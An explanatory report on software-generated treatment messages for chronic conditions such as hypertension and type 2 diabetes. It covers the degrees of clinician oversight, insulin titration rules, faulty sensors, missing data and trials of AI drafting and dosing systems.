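# Automated treatment messages to patients and clinician oversight in AI-supported care

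## The treatment follow-up cycle and the degrees of clinician involvement

Automated treatment messages are messages about a patient's own care that software writes, and sometimes sends, between visits to a clinician. They are used mostly to manage long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and heart failure, where treatment usually needs adjusting after the first prescription. The software reads data that the patient collects at home, proposes an action such as continuing a drug, changing its dose or stopping it (a *treatment recommendation*), and writes the proposal as a message to the patient. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist may read the message before it is sent, afterwards, or not at all.

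### Why health services want automation

*Titration* is the stepwise adjustment of a dose according to measured response, and clinicians often do it slowly. *Clinical inertia in cardiovascular risk management* reports that, among patients above the guideline target for their condition, clinicians left treatment unchanged for 49.3% of those with high blood pressure and 31.1% of those with diabetes. *Complementary Yet Distinct Roles of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and SGLT2 Inhibitors* cites a 2018 review in which people with poorly controlled diabetes waited more than a year, on average, for stronger treatment.

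The effect of each missed adjustment is less clear. In the first of these studies, 47.1% of the blood pressure patients whose treatment had stayed the same were still above target after 90 days, compared with 43.7% of those whose treatment had changed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For some patients, keeping the same prescription may have been sensible.

A better argument for faster titration comes from a trial without AI. In *Physician-led telemedical care enhances blood pressure control in hypertension*, 60 adults with high blood pressure measured it at home twice a day. A German hospital randomised half to biweekly calls, in which a physician reviewed the readings and adjusted the drugs, while the other half stayed with their general practitioners. After six months, systolic pressure (the upper number) fell by 15 mmHg with the calls and 4 mmHg without them. This was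 a small pilot at one site, and the calls may also have led people to take their tablets more regularly. Still, it suggests that frequent adjustment by a doctor improves blood pressure control.

Doctors' limited time is the obstacle to follow-up. The US government report *State of the Primary Care Workforce 2025* (HRSA, 2025) projects a shortage of primary care physicians equal to 70,610 full-time posts by 2038. Researchers at NYU Langone Health, using records from more than 2,000 US hospitals, found that messages through online patient portals rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. These messages were in addition to office visits, which returned to two or three per patient per year. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports from the same study that messages written by patients rose from 0.99 per patient in 2020 to 2.5 in 2025.

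### One turn of the cycle

Joan, an invented patient, is 58 and takes 5 mg of amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, once a day. Her doctor wants her home readings below 130/80 mmHg.

For six days Joan measures her blood pressure twice in the morning and twice in the evening, before taking her tablet, and the monitor sends each reading to her health record by Bluetooth. The measurement schedule comes from *A Remote Chronic Disease Management Program to Improve Cardiovascular and Metabolic Outcomes*, which describes the design of a trial of remote care for people with diabetes. Her 24 readings average 146/91. The software compares this average with her target, checks her other drugs and recent blood tests, and recommends 10 mg. Joan then receives a message with instructions to take 10 mg from the next day, report any swelling or dizziness, and measure again in four weeks.

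She has plenty of 5 mg tablets left, so she takes two a day. After a week her ankles swell, a known side effect, and she goes back to one tablet without telling anyone. Four weeks later her readings average 138/86.

Her record now holds the old average, the recommendation, the message, a dose of 10 mg and the new average. Only the dose is wrong. The next cycle starts from this record, and software that treats it as accurate will identify her as a patient who responded weakly to 10 mg and may need a second drug.

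### Four kinds of message

Joan could have received several sorts of message that month, and a mistake in some would have harmed her far more than a mistake in others. A reminder prompts her to do something already agreed, such as measuring her blood pressure this evening. General education describes what amlodipine does, in the same words for every reader. Individual advice concerns her own case, for example that her average is above target and a higher dose would probably help. An instruction to take 10 mg from tomorrow changes her treatment as soon as she follows it. An order sent to the pharmacy changes what she receives even if she never opens the message.

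The most important boundary in practice is between education and individual advice. Google's researchers had to define it for g-AMIE, a medical chatbot that must not give individual advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) defines individual advice as any diagnosis or management recommendation tailored to the patient. This includes recommendations about lifestyle changes and tests as well as drugs, so "people with high blood pressure should eat less salt" is education and "your readings mean you should eat less salt" is advice. The grammar of a message is a poor guide to whether it gives advice. For example, a reminder to take a tablet looks harmless, but if the patient's doctor stopped that tablet last week, the reminder is in effect a wrong instruction.

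Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, arrange medical software on a similar scale. It starts with general information, moves through the extraction and sorting of records to patient-specific recommendations, and ends with agents that draft orders and messages and queue them for a clinician's signature. An *autonomous message*, meaning one with individual treatment content that reaches the patient without a clinician's prior approval, is one step beyond the end of this scale. Reminders and general education do not count as autonomous messages, even when no human reads them first.

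### What clinicians can prevent and what they discover later

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a useful test for any form of human involvement, which is whether a person can act before the output takes effect. They compare a required approval to a gate, because nothing passes without it, and a power of veto to a switch, because the process runs unless somebody intervenes. The test does not depend on how much time passes. If Joan's message waits overnight in a batch for a nurse to release, the nurse can still stop it.

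The clinician has the most control when she writes the message herself from an AI draft. She can discard the draft or add something she knows about Joan that isn't in the record. In the next arrangement, *review before sending*, the message is already complete, and she approves, corrects or rejects it. Google's g-AMIE works this way. The chatbot takes the patient's history, and a physician then edits the proposed diagnosis and plan and authorises their release, or contacts the patient directly. Both arrangements can stop a wrong dose from reaching Joan, but they could not have prevented her from halving the correct dose without telling anyone. The time a message waits for the clinician also adds to the delay that automation was supposed to remove.

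An approval gate also works only if the reviewer actually checks the message. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as *automation bias*, and clinicians do let errors in AI drafts through. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that an approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, cite vigilance research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Several of them work for Grow Therapy, the company whose AI coaching tool they describe, and it benefits from lighter review. Staying alert is still a real problem, and it gets harder as the software improves because errors become rarer.

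A clinician can instead watch the conversation live and stop it if necessary. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), supervisors watched 100 patients' conversations with AMIE, the Google system from which g-AMIE derives. They never had to stop one for safety. Three times they spoke to the patient themselves, once because AMIE had treated a past operation as a future one. Live supervision allows such errors to be corrected as they happen, but it saves little labour because a trained person must watch every conversation in full.

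Under *retrospective review*, the clinician reads every message after it has gone out, so Joan may already have taken her first double dose. Whether that matters depends on the drug. A doctor who spots a wrong amlodipine dose the next morning can phone her with little harm done, but too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar the same night. Retrospective review can shorten a harm or prevent it from happening again, but it cannot undo the first dose.

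*Sampled review* covers only a fraction of the messages and is used to find patterns. If one message in 1,000 contains a certain dangerous error, a clinician who reads 500 messages at random has a 61% chance of seeing no example of it (0.999 to the power of 500). She would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Services therefore weight the sample. At Grow Therapy, software scores every conversation (352,649 by the time of the paper), and clinicians give priority to safety events and read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations. They also read a random selection of unflagged conversations. This random selection is easy to cut, but it should be the last part to go because it can expose errors that the scoring software misses. Through sampled review, the clinicians found that the safety monitor was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms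 to crisis services. The company changed the monitor's thresholds, but only after it had interrupted those conversations.

In the last arrangement, clinicians see only *escalated* cases. The software hands over a case and takes no further treatment action until a clinician decides. This can prevent harm in the cases that trigger a handover, but clinicians don't see the others until a complaint or a bad outcome draws attention to them. Joan's swollen ankles would not trigger a handover, because she told nobody about them. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is paying three teams to build heart failure agents of this kind. The agents are meant to provide some care on their own between visits and call in the clinical team when needed. ARPA-H is also paying a team at Stanford University to build a second AI system to monitor the agents.

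Clinicians can also set limits in advance, whichever arrangement follows. For example, a clinician using UpDoc, an insulin app for type 2 diabetes, chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the method of adjustment, according to the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained its clearance of the app. The software then computes each instruction and gives it to the patient without the clinician approving it individually. The maximum dose prevents the software from recommending more than that amount, but it doesn't prevent a wrong dose within the limit, for instance because the patient mistyped a reading.

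Services can mix these arrangements or move between them, as Utah's pilots of automated prescription renewal do in stages.

### Rules, predictive models and language models

How much checking a recommendation needs depends partly on what produced it. The simplest source is a fixed rule written in advance. In *A Self-Management Approach to Managing Hypertension Associated with CKD*, a trial in people with kidney disease, patients colour-coded their own home blood pressure readings. If they had four or more amber or red readings in two consecutive months, they were to contact the research team for the next step in a drug plan already agreed with a physician. Anyone can read such a rule in full, and the same readings always lead to the same recommendation, but the rule doesn't cover anything its writers left out.

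A predictive model uses the records of earlier patients to estimate, for example, how far Joan's blood pressure would fall on 10 mg or how likely her ankles are to swell. The estimate can be no more reliable than those records. To turn it into a recommendation, somebody must still decide how large an expected benefit justifies a given risk.

A large language model, the kind of system behind general chatbots, could read a note in which Joan complains about her ankles, compare it with a guideline, and write both the recommendation and the message. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, built a version of AMIE in which one part talks to the patient while another searches 627 guideline documents, drafts four treatment plans and merges them into one. They tested it over three simulated visits in each of 100 cases, and specialist physicians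 judged its plans at least as good as those of 21 primary care doctors. Because the patients were actors who did not receive the treatments, the test measured the quality of the reasoning but could not show whether the plans would improve patients' health.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) had a language model agent judge the urgency of 100 home readings five times each. All five answers matched for 83 of the readings.

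Some products divide the work for this reason. According to the law firm Steptoe, UpDoc uses a language model to handle the conversation and a locked algorithm to compute the dose. Joan could not tell from a fluent message which of these kinds of system had chosen her dose.

### Adapting to one patient and retraining the model

The software can use Joan's new average of 138/86 to revise her recommendation without changing the model, which is called *patient-level adaptation*. The developer can also combine it with data from many patients to change the model's parameters. This is called *retraining*, and it changes what the model does for all later patients.

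Patient-level adaptation can fail when a patient's usual readings are themselves unhealthy. One of the systems that Kim and colleagues compared used a z-score to measure each reading against the patient's previous 30 days: the reading minus the patient's average, divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of her readings). If a patient's systolic pressure has averaged 170 for a month with a standard deviation of 8, a new reading of 174 has a z-score of (174 − 170) / 8 = 0.5. That reading is normal for her but far too high by any guideline. Clinicians had judged that 104 of the readings in the study needed prompt action. This system flagged 18.3% of them, the language model agent flagged 88.5%, and fixed thresholds flagged 98.1% but also produced many false alarms.

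Kim and colleagues work for the company that makes the agent. They used past data, and their reference standard was the majority vote of three clinicians, who agreed unanimously on only 42.8% of readings. For these reasons, the exact percentages deserve some caution. The failure of the personal baseline does not depend on them, because it follows from the formula. A fairly simple remedy is to keep an absolute limit alongside the personal one and escalate any reading that crosses the absolute limit.

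When a model is retrained, errors in one group of patients' records can affect the care of others. Joan's record, with its false dose of 10 mg, makes no difference among thousands. But if many patients go back to their old dose without saying so, the new model will underestimate the effect of 10 mg and recommend a second drug too early to other patients. Those recommendations change care and therefore the data used to train the next model, which creates a *feedback loop*. An absolute limit on one patient's readings doesn't prevent this. The developer has to test each new version before release, monitor its performance afterwards and be able to restore the old one. Few research systems are equipped for that monitoring. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies of medical agents built on language models and found that about 98% had no means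 of detecting drift, the gradual loss of fit between a model and the patients it is used for.

Developers can also change what every patient receives without retraining a model. Grow Therapy did this when it changed its safety thresholds. The FDA has authorised UpDoc in advance to adjust the default fasting blood sugar range that its insulin titration targets. A new range could reach every patient whose clinician has kept the default, so such changes call for the same testing beforehand as a retrained model.

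## Revising a treatment recommendation from follow-up data

To revise a treatment recommendation, software collects new data, checks that they are recent and plausible, compares them with the patient's target, chooses from the actions a clinician has permitted, and schedules the next check. It went through this cycle once in a month for Joan's amlodipine. It can do so every few days for insulin, whose dosing rules are simple enough to work out by hand.

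### A basal insulin example

*Basal insulin* is a long-acting insulin, usually injected once a day, that controls blood sugar overnight and between meals. Its effect is clearest in the fasting reading, taken before breakfast. The American Diabetes Association's *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024), a chart from its standards for 2025, gives a starting dose of 10 units a day, or 0.1 to 0.2 units per kilogram of body weight. The clinician sets a fasting target, and the dose then goes up by, for example, 2 units every three days until the readings reach the target without hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar, commonly a reading below 70 mg/dL). If hypoglycaemia occurs and no clear cause is found, the dose goes down by 10–20%.

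Patients can adjust their own insulin doses. The American Diabetes Association's *Insulin Intensification in Type 2 Diabetes* (2024) describes patients raising or lowering their dose by 2 units every three days. Marrison, Bragg and Tran (2026) still support this pace in *Type 2 Diabetes*, a review for family doctors, allowing adjustments as often as every two to three days.

Marcus, another invented patient, weighs 80 kg. The weight formula gives him a starting dose of 8 to 16 units. His doctor chooses 10 and sets a fasting target of 80 to 130 mg/dL. The software averages his last three fasting readings.

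| Day | Last three fasting readings (mg/dL) | Average | Recommendation | New dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 186, 179, 181 | 182 | Add 2 units | 12 |
| 7 | 174, 170, 166 | 170 | Add 2 units | 14 |
| 10 | 163, 155, 159 | 159 | Add 2 units | 16 |
| 13 | 150, 144, 147 | 147 | Add 2 units | 18 |
| 16 | 138, 131, 136 | 135 | Add 2 units | 20 |
| 19 | 124, 96, 64 | 95 | Find the cause of the low; if none, cut by 10–20% | 16 to 18 |

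On day 19 the average is well within the target range, so software that used only the average would keep Marcus on 20 units and miss the reading of 64. The software therefore has to check individual readings for lows before it considers the average. It also has to ask Marcus whether he skipped dinner the night before, because if he did, the dose may be fine. He says he ate as usual, so the software recommends 18 units. It should also check his reading the next morning instead of waiting another three days.

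These numbers suit adults with type 2 diabetes and can be wrong for others. *Association between weight/body mass index and insulin dose requirements in gestational diabetes* describes an antenatal service that starts women on 14 units and tells them to add 4 units on each day that their fasting reading is 5.0 mmol/L (90 mg/dL) or more. Five increases take them to 34 units in five days, whereas five increases took Marcus to 20 units in 15 days.

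### When the dose should not go up

A high average doesn't always mean that the dose is too low. If Marcus records only one reading in three days, the average may be high because he ate pizza late one night. His doctor could require at least three readings from the past four days before any increase. This requirement looks like a technical setting, but it is a clinical choice. The FDA has authorised UpDoc, the insulin app, to change the number of readings in its average under a plan approved in advance. Using fewer readings would make the dose respond more to one night's high reading.

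Missed injections are more dangerous. If Marcus skipped two of his last three doses, his readings mostly show his blood sugar without insulin. 18 units might have been enough if he had taken them, and if the dose is raised to 20, he will get the full effect when he starts injecting regularly again. The software needs a record of the doses he took as well as the doses he was prescribed. Joan's record went wrong because it lacked this distinction.

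Food and other insulin can also distort the fasting reading. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that late eating and extra doses of fast-acting insulin at bedtime both interfere with titration rules, because the mealtime insulin is still working overnight. A connected pen can detect nights with a correction dose and leave them out of the calculation, but it can't detect an unreported midnight snack.

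An automated system should also not increase the insulin dose while a patient is ill. An infection can raise blood sugar for a few days, while a patient who is vomiting may eat nothing and need less insulin than usual. In both cases the readings reflect a temporary state, and a clinician should decide what to do.

The last limit is a dose ceiling. The clinical reference service epocrates, summarising the association's guidance, lists a basal dose above about 0.5 units per kilogram per day as one sign that a patient may be taking too much basal insulin. Another is a large fall in blood sugar between bedtime and morning. For Marcus, the dose ceiling is 40 units. Reaching it from 10 units would take 15 increases, or at least 45 days under the rule. His doctor should then reconsider the treatment, perhaps adding insulin at meals or another drug, because more basal insulin does little to lower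 high blood sugar after eating.

Before revising a recommendation, the software has to reject data that can't be right. Some countries measure blood sugar in mmol/L and others in mg/dL, and the numbers differ by a factor of 18. A reading of 7.8 is normal for many patients in mmol/L but impossible in mg/dL. The FDA's plan for UpDoc allows no unit conversion errors when the company adds a new source of data. The software also has to check dates, because a meter that reconnects after a month may upload old readings as if they were new.

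Every decision to hold the dose also needs its own follow-up check. Otherwise, Marcus could stay on 18 units for months because the software is waiting for a third reading.

### Trials of automated insulin titration

An early trial of such a rule used a smart speaker. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, randomised 32 adults with type 2 diabetes at four Stanford clinics to eight weeks of either a voice assistant or usual care. For each patient using the assistant, a clinician first chose the starting dose, target range and titration instructions. The patient then reported readings and doses in a daily conversation of about two minutes, and the assistant replied with the next dose. It used AI for the conversation and fixed rules to calculate the dose.

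Half of the patients with the assistant reached their fasting target within 15 days, while fewer than half of the usual care group reached it in 56 days. At the end of the trial, 13 of 16 patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of 16 with usual care. The assistant group also had more dose changes, an average of 7.3 against 1.6, which probably explains much of the result. Because the trial compared daily contact and frequent titration against occasional clinic visits, it can't show whether the assistant would do better than a nurse who phoned every day and applied the same rule.

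The safety data are limited. Neither group had a severe episode of hypoglycaemia, but zero events among 16 people is compatible with a true risk as high as 17% over eight weeks. The assistant group had 11 milder episodes and the usual care group logged 10. The usual care count may be too low, because those patients had to fill in an online log and many did so irregularly. Irregular logging also makes the adherence figures (83% with the assistant and 50% without) less reliable, since a patient who injected insulin but didn't log it looked like one who had missed a dose.

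The system tested in the trial has a commercial successor, UpDoc's app. Digital Health Insights reports that UpDoc's founders started the company three months after the trial ended, and that its chief executive is Vakili, a co-author of the trial. The law firm McGuireWoods dates the FDA's clearance of the app to 23 December 2025 and says the company calls it the first medical device software with a patient-facing language model. In its decision summary, the FDA lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The agency compared the app with d-Nav, an insulin-dosing system already on the market, and examined usability tests and software documents. It also requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic after updates, so the same inputs must always give the same dose. The trial is useful evidence for this way of titrating insulin, but it tested an earlier system and provides little evidence about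 whether patients understand and correctly answer the app's language model.

Newer studies have not settled the matter. In *Web-Based, Algorithm-Guided Insulin Titration in Insulin-Treated Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), 25 patients lowered their average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over roughly three months, from 8.6% to 7.4% in 24 weeks. The study had no control group, and the average insulin dose rose by only about 8%, from 0.73 to 0.79 units per kilogram per day, so some of the improvement may have come from more regular injections or from the attention patients received in the study.

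Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials in a search up to July 2026. They judged the systems safe so far but the trials small and short. One trial, described in epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025), randomised 149 hospital patients at three centres to five days of insulin doses set by either a machine learning system or senior endocrinologists. Blood sugar was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better with the system, so the headline's "improves" is too strong. The result does show that the system did about as well as specialists on a hospital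 ward. Doctors there accepted 98.9% of its recommendations, and staff could see whether a patient had eaten and received the last injection. At home, the software usually relies on the patient to report both.

### Language models and follow-up visits

A fixed rule can hold Marcus's dose when he reports vomiting but can't work out what he needs instead, which a language model might be able to do. The version of AMIE that Palepu and colleagues tested with actors has one agent that talks to the patient and another that plans the treatment. The first answers within seconds and keeps a record from visit to visit, including a summary of the patient, the likely diagnoses and the current plan. The planning agent can take up to a minute, typically reads about six full guidelines for a case, and attaches a citation to each recommendation.

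Specialists rated AMIE's overall plan as appropriate in 88% of first visits, compared with 74% for the primary care physicians. At the two follow-up visits the difference was no longer statistically significant. AMIE did better on the choice of treatment at the first follow-up (85% against 71%), and its treatment recommendations were precise enough in at least 90% of cases at every visit, against 70% or less for the physicians. A precise recommendation names the drug, dose and duration instead of, for example, only recommending an antibiotic. This detail is useful in a plan that a doctor will read, but in an autonomous message it also makes a mistake more dangerous, because a patient can act on a wrong dose straight away.

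Palepu and colleagues also worked with pharmacists to write 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. On the harder ones, with reference material available, AMIE answered 57.9% correctly and the physicians 47.8%. Either score would be low for a pharmacist. AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, so current models would probably score higher.

The study used actors as patients, and each case fixed the patient's response to treatment in advance. If AMIE had chosen too low a dose at the first visit, the actor would still have arrived at the second with the test results in the script. The study therefore could not test how one of AMIE's decisions affects the next, and using a better model would not remove this limit.

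### Learning a treatment policy from past records

Researchers describe treatment over time as a sequence of decisions. The *state* is the information the software has about the patient at the time of a decision, such as recent readings, the current dose and symptoms. The *action* is what it recommends, such as adding 2 units. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens next, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. Marcus's titration rule is a policy that people wrote. An algorithm can instead use past records to search for the policy with the highest total reward over time. The total matters because a dose increase that improves tomorrow's reading may cause hypoglycaemia next week.

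Suppose an algorithm has found such a policy in the records of 10,000 patients. The records show what happened under the doses that clinicians chose, which often differ from those the new policy would recommend. Judging the policy by the patients whose care happened to match it could mislead, because clinicians had reasons for their choices. The patients who received fast increases may have been sicker to begin with, or more reliable about measuring.

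*Off-policy evaluation* is the estimation of one policy's results from data that another policy produced. Its basic method, importance weighting, counts some patients more than others:

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ Πₜ [π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / b(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)]

Here V(π) is the expected total reward under the new policy π, n is the number of patients, and Rᵢ is the total reward of patient i. For each decision t, the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received, divided by the probability b that the clinicians would choose it. The formula multiplies these fractions across all of a patient's decisions. If the new policy would have made a patient's actual treatment twice as likely, that patient's reward counts twice.

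Multiplying the fractions quickly leaves very few patients by whom to judge the new policy. Suppose each patient had ten decisions, clinicians kept or raised the dose with equal probability, and the new policy picks one of the two with certainty each time. Each fraction is then either 1/0.5 = 2 or 0. Only one patient in 1,024 received the treatment the new policy would have chosen all ten times, and each of these patients has a weight of 1,024. About ten of the 10,000 patients therefore count, and one bad outcome among them could change the conclusion about the policy.

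Analysts can make the estimate steadier by limiting the largest weights, which adds some bias, or by considering only policies close to what clinicians already do, which rules out larger changes in treatment. Neither helps with an action that clinicians never took, because the records contain no examples of it to weight. The method also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcome. If a doctor kept Marcus's dose low because he looked frail, and didn't write this down, the weights are wrong and the data won't show the error. A learned policy can look excellent on past records and still need a careful trial before anyone relies on it.

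### Safer learning and glucose agents in simulation

The alternative is to learn while treating patients, which raises the question of how the first patients fare. Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* for the intensity of monitoring, leaving treatment decisions to clinicians. In their simulation, a patient's health is a whole number that rises or falls by one at a time, and 0 is a critical state. At each step the service chooses ordinary or intensive monitoring. Intensive monitoring costs more but makes improvement more likely, and reaching the critical state carries a large penalty. Under their assumptions, the best policy is to monitor intensively every patient whose health is at or below a certain threshold.

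The algorithm starts with a deliberately optimistic estimate of how much intensive monitoring helps, so it monitors too many patients closely at first and fewer as data come in. A setting called the prior strength determines how many imaginary past observations the estimate counts for. With a strength of 10, the threshold fell below the best level at least once in 82 of 100 simulated runs, so some patients got less monitoring than they should have. This happened in 50 runs with a strength of 100, in 6 with 500, and in none with 1,000. A higher strength also means more work for staff and slower learning.

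The safety guarantee holds only if the first guess errs on the safe side. For monitoring, the safe side is to watch the patient more closely, which rarely causes serious harm. Insulin dosing has no safe side, because too much and too little are both dangerous. The model also assumes that the service observes every patient's state of health at every step, even under ordinary monitoring.

In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) let language models control the insulin of simulated people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. The models could give doses through a pump, request finger-prick tests and keep notes about the patient. The 212 three-day tasks included cancelled meals, exercise, illness, leaking pumps and faulty sensors. Claude Opus 5.5, deciding once an hour, scored 73.5 out of 100. OpenAPS, an open-source controller that follows fixed rules and decided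 every 15 minutes, scored 71.2. The four other language models scored below OpenAPS, between 66.3 and 70.6.

The score is an example of a reward, and it contains judgements that a clinician might dispute. Half of it depends on time with blood sugar between 72 and 144 mg/dL, 35% on avoiding readings below 70, and 15% on stability. Through the second part, an extra percentage point of time below 70 lowers the score by about 2.3 points, nearly five times as much as an extra percentage point of time in range raises it. But this penalty stops growing once blood sugar is below 70 for 15% of the time, or 3.6 hours a day, so this part of the score does not discourage hypoglycaemia beyond that level.

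Two of the smaller experiments are relevant to patient messages. In a week-long test of patient-level adaptation in six simulated patients, the score rose from 71.1 to 74.4 when the agent kept its notes from one day to the next, and to 78.7 when it also reviewed each day and planned ahead. In a case with a leaking pump, the agent's score rose from 55.2 to 98.4 when it received meal details and written reports of events. Making decisions eight times as often without this information added only 10.5 points. Each figure comes from one simulated run, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. Still, asking Marcus what happened last night may help more than recalculating his dose more often.

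The agent's worst failure among the cases Li and colleagues describe in detail followed another leak. A simulated teenager's pump was delivering only 15% of the intended insulin. After about 13 hours the agent replaced the tubing set, and delivery recovered. When the leak came back, the agent attributed her high blood sugar to food or a change in her insulin needs and kept giving more insulin. It delivered 59 doses over the three days, and her blood sugar was in range 10.7% of the time, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS. Software would make the same mistake if it concluded that Joan responds weakly to 10 mg.

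None of these simulations is evidence that patients will do better, but they are a cheap way to find failures like this one before a real teenager wears the pump.

### When the readings are wrong

In another simulated case, a nine-year-old girl's sensor read about 94 mg/dL when a finger-prick meter showed 50. The agent had requested the meter test, gave her sugar, and recalled the sensor error the next morning. A real sensor fault in 2025 caused falsely low readings instead.

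The FreeStyle Libre 3 is a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the skin that patients use to make treatment decisions, usually without a finger-prick test. On 24 November 2025 its manufacturer, Abbott (2025), announced that some Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. The fault came from one production line and affected about 3 million sensors in the United States, roughly half of which had already expired or been used. Abbott had received 736 reports of severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all in other countries. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* updates the count to 860 serious injuries as of 7 January 2026, with no additional deaths. These events may be linked to the fault, but the reports don't establish that it caused each one.

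Falsely low readings can lead people to skip insulin or eat sugar they don't need, and with automated titration they could also lead to a lasting change in dose. Suppose Marcus is on 20 units and wears a faulty sensor. His true fasting level is 180, the sensor reads 65, and he reports a normal dinner. The software finds a low reading without a clear cause and cuts the dose by 20%, to 16 units. His blood sugar rises, but the sensor still reads low, so the software cuts the dose again. After three cuts he is taking about 10 units, half his starting dose, and his true blood sugar is still climbing.

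Each dose cut follows the rule. A check for impossible values wouldn't stop the cuts, because 65 is a possible reading, and a nurse who reviewed the message would see a low value followed by a sensible reduction. A second, independent measurement could reveal the fault. Abbott told users to check with a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor reading didn't match their symptoms or expectations. Software could require the same test before it cuts a dose for a patient who feels well, as long as this never delays treatment for an actual low. It could also check for sudden drops in a patient's average glucose after a sensor change, or for many dose reductions among patients with sensors from the same production lot.

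According to Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025), a letter to customers, the company learned of the problem through its product monitoring, where users had reported false lows. Abbott's public announcement instead attributes the discovery to internal testing. The users who reported false lows had seen their readings and doubted them. If software reads the sensor and sends only the new dose, fewer patients will have the chance to question the reading, which is a good reason to include it in the message.

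Replacing the sensor doesn't correct Marcus's dose. He would still be on 10 units, and the next three-day cycle would add only 2. The service needs a record of which readings led to which dose, so it can find every patient whose treatment changed because of a faulty sensor and have a clinician review the dose.

### When the patient stops replying

Missing data are easier to detect than false data, but software can still misinterpret them. Suppose Marcus is back on 18 units, his last average was 118, and he has sent nothing for ten days. His record shows a patient at target with no reported symptoms. It would look the same whether he was well and had grown tired of measuring, or had run out of test strips, stopped his insulin or gone into hospital.

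The Stanford trial offers weak evidence that patients who log less data also have poorer control. Patients with the voice assistant logged data on an average of 50 of the 56 days. The 13 who reached control averaged 54 days, so the other three must have averaged about 33. Three patients are too few to establish a pattern, and the cause could run either way, since the assistant couldn't adjust doses without data. But a service that judged its success by the readings it received would have had the least data on the patients who were doing worst.

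If 70 of a service's 100 patients send readings and 56 of those 70 are at target, the service can report a success rate of 80%. The true rate for all 100 lies anywhere from 56%, if none of the other 30 is at target, to 86%, if all of them are. The missing readings can also mislead a model that later learns from these outcomes.

For a single patient, the software should replace "at target" with "unknown" once the last reading is too old to support a decision. It should not then raise the dose or send a message that the treatment is working. Keeping the dose the same isn't a safe default either. Marcus goes on injecting 18 units of insulin whether or not anyone is checking, and if he is too ill to eat, the dose that suited him last week could be too much tonight. Each instruction therefore needs an expiry date, after which the service tries to reach him another way and, if he still doesn't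 answer, hands the case to a clinician. How long to wait depends on the drug. For insulin, it is a matter of days.

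## Clinician review before a message is sent

The usual protection against a wrong automated message is for a clinician to review it before it is sent. Most research on this kind of review concerns AI-drafted replies to questions that patients send through an online portal. These replies differ from dose messages like Joan's because the patient starts the exchange and can ask about anything. But the reviewer has much the same task, which is to notice errors or omissions in a message that already reads well.

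### From the patient's question to the sent reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians at Stanford reviewed AI-drafted replies in the summer of 2023. Suppose a patient, Joan, writes that her ankles have swollen since her dose went up. The hospital's Epic record system passes her message to a language model, which sorts it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then drafts a reply using the written instructions for that category, Joan's message, the note from her last clinic visit, and a few items from her record, such as her age and allergies. Joan's doctor sees the draft alongside the message, starts from the draft or a blank page, edits the text and sends it.

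The model receives only these extracts. If Joan's last visit was before the dose change, the note won't mention the new 10 mg dose, and the draft may suggest a cause for the swelling that makes sense only at the old dose. The doctor has to open the full record to find the new one.

Of the 12,844 messages that Stanford clinicians answered, 75% had a draft. Stanford didn't use the system for messages in other languages, messages with attachments, or messages written on a patient's behalf. Leaving out the last group was sensible. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test on the portal messages of 12- to 17-year-olds, in which GPT-4 recognised only 76% of the messages that somebody else had written for the patient.

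### Errors that physicians missed

Biro and colleagues tested reviewers in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening result of too little insulin) as a stomach bug.

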